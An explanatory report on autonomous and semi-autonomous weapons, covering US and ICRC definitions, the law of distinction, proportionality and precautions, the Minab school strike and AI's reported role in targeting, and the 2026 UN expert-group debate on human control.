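# Restrained, discriminating weapons and human control of autonomous military systems in combat

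## What the weapons are and what the law asks of them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may steer itself to them. Armed forces have had both kinds for decades, mainly to shoot down missiles and aircraft. In the 2020s, the war between Russia and Ukraine brought some of the same functions to cheap drones. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to all of these weapons, although its treaties contain almost nothing about autonomy as such. Governments have discussed special rules for well over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous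 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounted in July 2026.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has roughly six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. People or machines find an object, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack it, strike it and assess the damage. Militaries divide the sequence in different ways, and the steps often overlap.

A unit hunting a column of tanks can automate at least part of each step. To find the tanks, software can scan hours of drone video and flag anything with the right shape. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to do this, because analysts had more footage than they could watch. To identify the tanks, software compares sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings that a system treats as a target, such as the outline of a hull or the heat of an engine. Radars and cameras have long tracked moving objects automatically,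 and any guided weapon automates part of the strike. To help assess the result, software can compare pictures from before and after, though a person still has to judge whether a second strike is worthwhile.

The decision to strike is the hard step. It requires selecting a target from everything in view and judging that hitting it is lawful and worth doing. A machine can select a target by matching an object to a profile and then release a weapon, but neither action amounts to that judgment.

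The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The weapon may still acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

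These categories currently apply to the weapon, which leaves a gap earlier in the targeting process. Planning software can now combine sensor feeds and propose lists of targets, and a person who approves such a list has selected the targets, however briefly they looked at it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that software able to select targets and direct an attack should count as a weapon system. Some members of Congress want a similar change. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning.

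### The Pentagon's categories and the ICRC's definition

A Department of Defense directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once active, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive classes it as a kind of autonomous weapon because the machine still picks the targets, though commentators often place it between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

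A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A group means a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a type of tank. An operator who sends a drone against the column on the north road has selected a target group. If the operator instead orders the drone to hit any tank of a certain model wherever it finds one, it is operating as an autonomous weapon.

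How tightly the group must hold together is unclear. Just Security describes a difficult case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation, but the more they have to search and compare, the weaker the claim that a person chose what they hit.

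At the Pentagon, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment. A programme office in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer that its weapon be classified in an exempt category.

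A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions remain the latest public ones.

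The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in war and promote the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same core definition. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It adds that after a person activates the weapon, sensor readings that match a general target profile trigger the strike. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

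The two definitions agree on most modern weapons. A missile is not autonomous under either one merely because it steers itself to a target that someone chose. But a mine that explodes when a heavy enough vehicle passes fits the ICRC's definition, which covers crude devices and does not require artificial intelligence, while the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. The American test is whether an operator selected the target. The ICRC puts more weight on what the user could know when switching the weapon on, which is closer to the question a legal adviser has to answer.

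Many officials and journalists use neither set of definitions and instead describe a person as in, on or out of the decision "loop". These labels only roughly match the Pentagon's categories.

| Loop label | Nearest Pentagon category | Who selects the target | Can the operator stop an attack under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | The operator | Depends on the weapon; often not after launch |
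| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, if there is time |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Often not |

The last column shows that, contrary to what the terms may suggest, a person "in the loop" can have less power to stop a weapon than one "on the loop". This is the main problem with the terms. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human "in the loop", because someone picked its target, but that person usually can't call the missile back. The crew of a ship's automatic gun are only "on the loop", but they can switch it off.

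The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop". Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack, which Just Security points out would put the operator "in the loop". Officials also use "in the loop" to mean different things. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes such systems as those "in which a human initiates actions", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but neither phrase specifies who selects the target.

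### Old functions and new pressures

Autonomous weapons predate modern AI. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, lists four systems that have been around for decades. Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that fires at missiles approaching a ship. Aegis links a warship's radars to its interceptors, and Patriot is a similar system on land. Harpy, an Israeli design from around 1990, is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles until it senses an enemy radar and then dives on it. Under set conditions, each of the four can select and attack a target without a person approving the shot.

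These weapons were manageable mostly because of where they were used. Very little else looks like a missile crossing open sea at high speed. The ICRC observes that militaries still typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. (Mines are the large exception.) It also observes that these limits are loosening. Aegis and Patriot follow written rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. Newer systems use machine learning, in which the software derives its own rules from training examples, and their errors in unfamiliar scenes are hard to predict. ARI considers this change in software the real break with the past, which seems broadly right, though moving from open sky to a town would be a large step with any software.

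It is unclear whether anyone yet uses a fully autonomous attack drone. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, in service since February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, and Just Security cites reports that it can find and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says in the same paper both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Some of this confusion comes from secrecy, and some from treating what a drone can do as proof of how its crews use it.

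Militaries want more autonomy for three main reasons, and the most immediate is jamming. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. The drone then drifts off or falls. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight and finish the attack after losing the signal. ARI considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy and also the most dangerous setting for it, because operators can no longer call the weapon off.

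The second reason is speed. A ship's crew may have seconds to deal with an incoming missile, which is why automatic defences came first. In attack, the side that sees and acts sooner has an advantage. US forces used AI in attacking 2,000 targets in Iran with more than 2,000 munitions within 96 hours, according to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer cited by Task & Purpose, a military news site. That is about one target every three minutes. The figure doesn't show how much of the target selection the software did or how carefully people checked it. According to the revised targeting doctrine, quoted by NDTV, the pace of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

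According to an estimate in CSIS's paper, drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A single small drone hitting a target can occupy three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer, a commander. At that rate, a hundred drones flying at once would need several hundred people. Defenders face the same staffing problem. In October 2025, Russia sent about 5,300 long-range attack drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities.

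The United States is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants to begin operating by October 2027. "Today we need both quality and quantity," Hegseth said when he announced it on 30 September 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission from a leaked memo. It is about building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement emphasises volume and price, though such statements are a poor guide to how a force will fight.

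### Three rules of law

Whatever the machine does, the law addresses the people who use it. Three rules on the conduct of attacks matter most.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at enemy fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. For example, a gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at the civilian bus behind it.

Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Destroying one parked army lorry cannot justify bringing down the occupied block of flats beside it.

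The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If bombing a rail depot at night would work as well as bombing it at noon, when civilian staff are there, the commander should wait for night.

All three depend on circumstances, and proportionality requires comparing things that no sensor measures. The ICRC concludes that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. The American directive likewise places the duty to follow the law of war on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. States disagree about how much control over each attack this duty implies.

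As the ICRC reads the law, the user of an autonomous weapon must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is easiest with a military objective by nature, an object that is military in itself, such as a tank or warship. A farmhouse is harder, because it becomes a lawful target when enemy soldiers fire from it and stops being one after they leave, while its shape and heat may stay the same. People are harder still, since a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at that moment.

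### Precision, discrimination and restraint

People can still break these rules with an accurate weapon, because precision doesn't guarantee discrimination or restraint. People often confuse the three when arguing about "smart" weapons. Precision is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Discrimination is how well the weapon and its users distinguish lawful targets from protected people and objects. Restraint means limits on when, where, against what and how often they use it.

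Suppose a battalion sends up an armed drone to stop enemy supply lorries. The drone carries four small missiles, each accurate to within half a metre. Its target profile is any large vehicle with a warm engine. The battalion doesn't restrict it to a stretch of road, set an end time or limit how many of the four missiles it may fire. Over an afternoon the drone hits four vehicles through the middle of the cab: two army lorries, a grain lorry and a removal van.

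The drone's precision was close to perfect. It had almost no discrimination, because the profile fitted a farmer's lorry as well as an army one. The battalion had also imposed no restraint. A more accurate missile would have killed the same drivers. The battalion could have restrained the same drone by confining it to one stretch of road for one hour, after making sure that civilian traffic was gone. It would have needed a profile that only military vehicles fit, or a person looking at the picture before each shot, to achieve discrimination.

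## Whether precise weapons reduce harm and limit war

Militaries often describe a weapon's precision by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. A missile with a CEP of 10 metres lands within 10 metres of its aim point half the time, but the CEP does not limit how far away it may land the rest of the time.

An idealised formula fills in the rest. Suppose the shots centre on the aim point and scatter equally in every direction, following the usual bell curve. Then:

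chance of landing within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

If a warhead can destroy a certain bunker from up to 10 metres away, r is 10. With a CEP of 10 metres, r/CEP is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 1/2, or a 50 percent chance of success. With a CEP of 3 metres, r/CEP is about 3.33 and its square is about 11.1. Two to the power of −11.1 is roughly 0.00045, so about one missile in 2,200 lands too far away and the chance of success is about 99.95 percent.

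Accuracy also saves ammunition. If the shots are independent, an attacker needs about (CEP/r)² of them for an even chance of at least one hit. A bomber crew with a CEP of 100 metres would need a hundred bombs for the same bunker. About fifty of those would land more than 100 metres from the aim point, and in a town they could do far more harm than a bomb that hit the bunker.

Real weapons miss in more complicated ways than this. A wrong map coordinate shifts every shot in the same direction, jamming can pull a satellite-guided weapon off course, and a missile whose engine fails may come down kilometres away.

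The formula also doesn't account for whether the aim point was on the right object. If planners have mistaken a school for a barracks, a missile with a 3-metre CEP has a 99.95 percent chance of landing within 10 metres of its aim point on the school. With weapons this accurate, such mistakes easily outnumber misses. If one target in every hundred were wrong, planners would send about twenty times as many missiles at the wrong object as would land more than 10 metres from their aim point.

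### Why precise strikes kill civilians

Studies of civilian deaths usually separate collateral damage from misidentification. Collateral damage happens when attackers hit their intended military target and the blast also kills civilians nearby. Misidentification happens when attackers mistake civilians or a civilian building for a military target and deliberately attack them. A more accurate weapon with a smaller charge reduces only collateral damage. In Kabul in August 2021, as Lawfare recounts, a US strike on misidentified people killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, even though the missile hit the car that the crew had chosen.

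The frequency of each cause is hard to establish. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, called misidentification "the leading cause of inadvertent engagements" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. It concluded that better target recognition could reduce civilian deaths. The claim about misidentification covers only inadvertent engagements, which are attacks on something the attacker didn't mean to attack, so misidentification is almost bound to be the leading cause. The commission did not estimate what share of all civilian deaths misidentification causes.

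Azmat Khan tried to measure something closer to that in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, which The New York Times published in December 2021. She obtained the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against Islamic State. The military had attributed only 4 percent of the cases to misidentification. At the strike sites that reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. By those figures, misidentification is less frequent than collateral damage but kills or injures more people per incident. The sites weren't a random sample, but the military's figure has a worse flaw, because a force that has killed the wrong people may keep recording them as fighters.

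Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US military, spent years studying records of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. *Changing of the Guard* (2013), which he wrote with Sarah Holewinski, reported that drone strikes there were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by piloted aircraft. Drone crews had accurate missiles and could watch a target for hours, so poor guidance is an unlikely explanation, and the paper recommended better training. But the underlying study is classified, so outsiders can't check whether drones were given harder missions. Lewis has since proposed AI tools to help crews avoid such casualties, such as software that warns them when civilians enter the area or when the object in view may not be the one they were tracking earlier. Nobody appears to have published evidence of how many deaths such tools would prevent.

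### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Four months later, the attack was still the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

Counts of the dead differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a toll of at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, from Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters spoke with teachers, parents and rescuers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian officials gave higher figures in the first weeks, from 168 to 180. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe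 into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist objected that no independent source had confirmed these figures and that the number of new graves didn't match. The later counts draw on more than official statements, and a toll of around 150, mostly children, now seems fairly secure.

President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence. Within days, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali. Munitions experts who studied photographs of the fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to Just Security, and only the United States is known to have fired Tomahawks in this war. At least two strikes hit the school directly. Two stray guided missiles are very unlikely to hit the same building, so the planners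 almost certainly aimed at it.

They seem to have done so because their information was about ten years old. In 2013 the school shared a compound with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identified an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had its own website.

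At least one American analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, The Decoder reports, but the military's systems didn't share information properly and the note went unseen. The target record still described a naval facility when the war began. One source told CNN that "it was obviously old info," according to The New Arab.

The Pentagon has an official account but hasn't published it. Investigators from outside US Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted their findings to the command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. A US official attributed the delay since then to the number of failures, which went back years and involved several layers of the system, but The Straits Times' sources said Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. In mid-October the Pentagon still described the investigation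 as ongoing. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from leaks and from people who may want to shift the blame.

### What is known of AI's part

Central Command used AI in the campaign. Senior officials said it relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The software company Palantir builds this system, which grew out of Project Maven and includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude is one component of a much larger system, so Defense One (2026) considers it misleading to ask, as many people did after the strike, whether Claude picked the school.

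No public evidence shows that any software proposed the school as a target. The site had been in the military's database since the time when the school and the base shared a compound, so the original entry probably predates Project Maven, which began in 2017. In March, officials thought an AI error unlikely. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* went further and blamed people. A reviewer who had only the outdated record, and did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones, would have had little reason to doubt it.

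By October, the Pentagon's investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. This doesn't necessarily contradict what officials said in March, because software can pass on an outdated record without malfunctioning, and staff can still trust the result too much. But until the Pentagon releases the report, outsiders can't tell whether "over-reliance" means that a person skipped a check, that the schedule left no time for one, or that someone assumed the software had already done it.

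Older test results don't help much here. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The system has changed since then, and the failure in Minab was different. A program could have correctly recognised the building as a building and still failed to detect that children were inside.

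The US military claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but this does not show that it chose the ones that crews struck. If the sworn figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours is also right, crews struck about half of them on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he insisted that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Arab News reported.

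Planners can prepare a target months ahead, so eighty-six seconds isn't the time spent on each one. But according to The New Arab, analysts hadn't finished updating the records before the strikes began. A slower first day would have given them more time, though it might not have saved the school, because its record had been wrong for about a decade, including years when there was no war to rush the people in charge of it. At this volume, even a small error rate is dangerous. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first thousand, an error rate of 0.1 percent would have been enough to kill about 150 people.

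In law, even an accurate strike is indiscriminate if the attacker doesn't direct it at a specific military objective. In a non-binding report, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack in Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. It reached the same finding about a strike in Lamerd that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 people.

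Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the narrower charge that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. This charge seems easier to defend. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, which here included a school website, public satellite images and a seven-year-old warning from the military's own analyst. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images of the area within a week of the attack. The person who approved the strike may well have seen none of this, in which case the failure lies with those who maintained the database and those who decided to use it without a fresh check.

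### Whether accuracy makes force easier to use

People who favour accurate weapons can accept all of this. They argue that a typical strike does less harm when it lands where the attacker intended, and that attackers without accurate weapons would usually use cruder ones rather than not attack.

*Discriminate Deterrence*, published in 1988 by a US government commission under Fred Iklé and Albert Wohlstetter, makes a well-known version of the case. American plans for a major war with the Soviet Union then relied heavily on nuclear weapons. The report argues that an enemy might not believe a threat to answer a limited attack with mutual destruction. It also argues that accurate long-range conventional weapons could take over many of the tasks assigned to nuclear ones, and would let a president respond without killing millions.

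More precise weapons can use smaller charges. The radius of heavy blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so a weapon that lands twice as close can do the same damage to its target with about an eighth of the charge. Precise weapons can also destroy a target in fewer strikes. From 1965, American crews flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, mostly with unguided weapons, and failed to bring it down. They succeeded in 1972 with laser-guided bombs.

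That evidence is about harm per target. Total harm also depends on how many targets a military attacks, and accuracy lets it attack more. At a CEP of 100 metres, an air force would have needed about 100,000 bombs to give each of the first day's thousand targets in Iran an even chance of a hit within 10 metres of its aim point. No air force could have dropped that many in a day. Guided weapons made it possible to carry out a thousand strikes in a day, while making each strike less destructive.

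The National Security Commission on AI argued that if the rules required a person to authorise every step of every lethal attack, commanders might turn to less precise, unguided weapons and cause more collateral damage. This is plausible where commanders have such weapons available and face no similar rule for using them, but the commission gave no example of it happening.

A more recent article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons on related grounds. It argues that the law regulates how people use a weapon and seldom the weapon itself. Suppose an autonomous anti-tank weapon may confuse a tank with a heavy construction vehicle. Sending it into an area with both may still be lawful if destroying the tanks is militarily critical, no more discriminate weapon is available and the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. The article presents such weapons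 as a further step towards less brutal warfare. Much depends on whether a more discriminate weapon is available, and commanders judge that themselves, often in a hurry.

Critics have long feared that leaders will be quicker to use a weapon they consider clean. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while doing less blast damage to nearby towns. When the American plan to build it became public in 1977, opponents in Europe and the United States objected that it would be easier for a general to request and for a president to approve. President Carter deferred production in 1978, and President Reagan ordered it in 1981. The same dispute resumed after the Pentagon decided in 2018 to put a low-yield warhead on some submarine missiles.

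Both sides of these disputes agreed that the weapons were more usable. Supporters thought this made the threat believable and so made war less likely. The Pentagon claimed that its low-yield warhead would make Russia less tempted to use a small nuclear weapon first, while critics thought it would make the United States more tempted. Nobody has used either weapon in war, which could be due to successful deterrence, luck, or a taboo strong enough to outweigh the temptation.

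There is more evidence about conventional weapons, but it is hard to interpret. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, although the two countries were not at war. The same campaign is hard to imagine with heavy bombers or infantry. But drones also keep pilots out of danger, which may explain more of their appeal than accuracy does. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke ran survey experiments in the 2010s and found Americans more willing to support an attack with drones than one with ground troops. Such surveys are only indirect evidence of how presidents decide on real operations, because they measure public opinion about hypothetical ones.

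Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, makes a similar argument about AI. She told Arab News that people remain responsible for mistakes when they use AI systems, but that the systems obscure their sense of responsibility, which "can lead to a greater willingness to use force". This could happen even if the software made each strike more accurate. Her claim is about psychology, and is not yet supported by a measurement of how often leaders choose force because of this effect.

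Governments can also loosen their restraint without changing their weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The administration also lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. They can't prove this, and some may have been defending their own work, but someone assigned to map the civilians around a target in Minab would have had a good chance of finding a school.

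## How much human control to require

Hardly anyone in this debate wants machines to fight without people, and few governments want to ban every weapon that picks its own targets. The disagreement is over how much a person must know and decide before such a weapon attacks, and whether some targets should be off limits to machines. A government can choose among four main standards, which come from the Pentagon, a UN expert group, the ICRC and a coalition of campaigners.

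### The four standards

The American standard is the oldest. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say "appropriate" is flexible because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town call for different levels of judgment. They say people exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and don't have to steer it or approve each shot.

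A 2018 American working paper for the UN group argued that the goal should be weapons that carry out their commanders' intentions, and that more manual control doesn't always achieve this. A crew dropping unguided bombs does more of the aiming by hand than a crew dropping guided ones, but hits its intended target less often. The directive binds only the US military, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, as the 2026 revision, still unpublished, may do.

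The GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts, works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons lawful. The contentious term was "context-appropriate". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked states in 2025 whether using it meant accepting that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects and attacks a target. Most of the later argument was about how far to accept indirect control.

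The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two firm rules in addition to a general requirement of control. The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

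The ban depends on what sets the weapon off. It would allow a missile that detects and strikes tanks, even though the missile will probably kill the crew, but not one that detects and strikes human outlines. The wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. A weapon that homes in on a soldier's phone would presumably count as targeting a person. A soldier on a motorcycle is harder to classify, and Russian troops have often attacked on motorcycles.

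The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because soldiers may be wounded, sick or surrendering by the time the weapon reaches them. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. It supports the second rule because ordinary objects, unlike tanks, gain and lose the status of lawful targets, as when a bus carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon.

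Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition told the UN group that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control.

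"Meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate" until someone defines it. Article 36, the British organisation that popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013, has partly defined it. In *Target profiles* (2020), it proposed banning systems that can change the conditions under which they apply force, systems whose conditions people can't effectively understand, and systems that target people. Users of any other system would have to understand the weapon and control when, where and for how long it operates.

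### What the UN group agreed

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is not legally binding. In November the treaty's members gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

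On the last day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded which weapons the elements cover. According to an unofficial, software-generated United Nations transcript, he explained that a weapon's capability is decisive, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can select and attack targets alone therefore seems to count even if its crew normally approves every shot. The elements cover a system if people give it a whole class of targets and let it choose among them, but not if it attacks only a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. This is close to the Pentagon's boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it leaves the same difficulty with a tank column that scatters after the drones have taken off.

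The group's central requirement is "control and human judgement". Delegates spent much of the final week on the order of those words. Israel objected that the older phrase, "human judgement and control", could be taken to require continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. Portugal argued that control must be inherently human. Britain, which also preferred the new order, answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Greece and Canada preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

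The wording matters because, if "control" can mean a geofence, a timer or a software lock, a military can have plenty of it while the operator does very little. Separately requiring human judgement keeps the requirement from becoming purely technical, but doesn't specify when somebody has to exercise that judgement.

A list of measures is supposed to set out what the requirement means in practice. The December draft listed five measures, and delegates reworked them until the last days of the talks.

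Under the first measure in the December draft, states would operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, and a human would assess the legal obligations, considering in particular the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and attack targets. The measure also called for due regard for ethical considerations, but the adopted report does not mention ethics, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A legal adviser could satisfy the measure without ever seeing the object that the weapon hits. New Zealand worried that wording under discussion in September would let states comply by making the assessment without acting on it, and the ICRC agreed that people have to act on what they conclude.

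Another measure, in the December version, required users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. By the final week, the wording under discussion no longer included the number of attacks, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The draft never set a maximum area or duration. The ICRC defended this, pointing out that the measures don't prescribe thresholds and reflect what armed forces already do. But a commander can't tell from the measures whether a search area of 50 square kilometres is too large.

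The group then considered changes that a weapon makes to its own mission. Under the December rule, a system must not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning as it operates. On 3 September the chair said he had chosen "material" throughout because he found words like "substantially" too vague, according to that day's United Nations transcript. "Material" is also fairly vague. Flying around a storm is presumably immaterial, and adding lorries to a list of tanks is clearly material, but searching two kilometres beyond the assigned area could be either. Human Rights Watch had described the safeguard more strictly, as ensuring that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters.

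The fourth measure was about switching the weapon off. The December draft accepted either timely deactivation or a built-in mechanism for the weapon to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone whose link to its operators has been jammed could therefore still meet the standard by shutting down after twenty minutes, though it could attack several targets before then.

The last of the December measures would have confined these weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC treats "military objects" as a version of its own restriction to military objectives by nature, but the phrase is looser, since it may also cover a farmhouse full of soldiers. The July draft omitted the restriction, and the ICRC tried and failed to restore it in the final week with its own stricter wording.

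On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph directing states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted version also drops references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

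It is also unclear how much of the list states have to follow. Canada told the group that the measures were not existing obligations, did not all have to be applied together, and should depend on circumstances. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. The ICRC took a middle position, that every measure is necessary but its details may vary. For instance, users must always be able to limit the area a weapon operates in, but they don't have to impose the same limit every time. The list is a meaningful test only under the ICRC's reading, because a government that can choose among the measures can skip any that its weapon would fail.

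### The case for looser control

Türkiye gave the fullest statement of what it thinks the agreement does not require. Before the adoption, its delegate said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate added that the rule on mission parameters still allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript.

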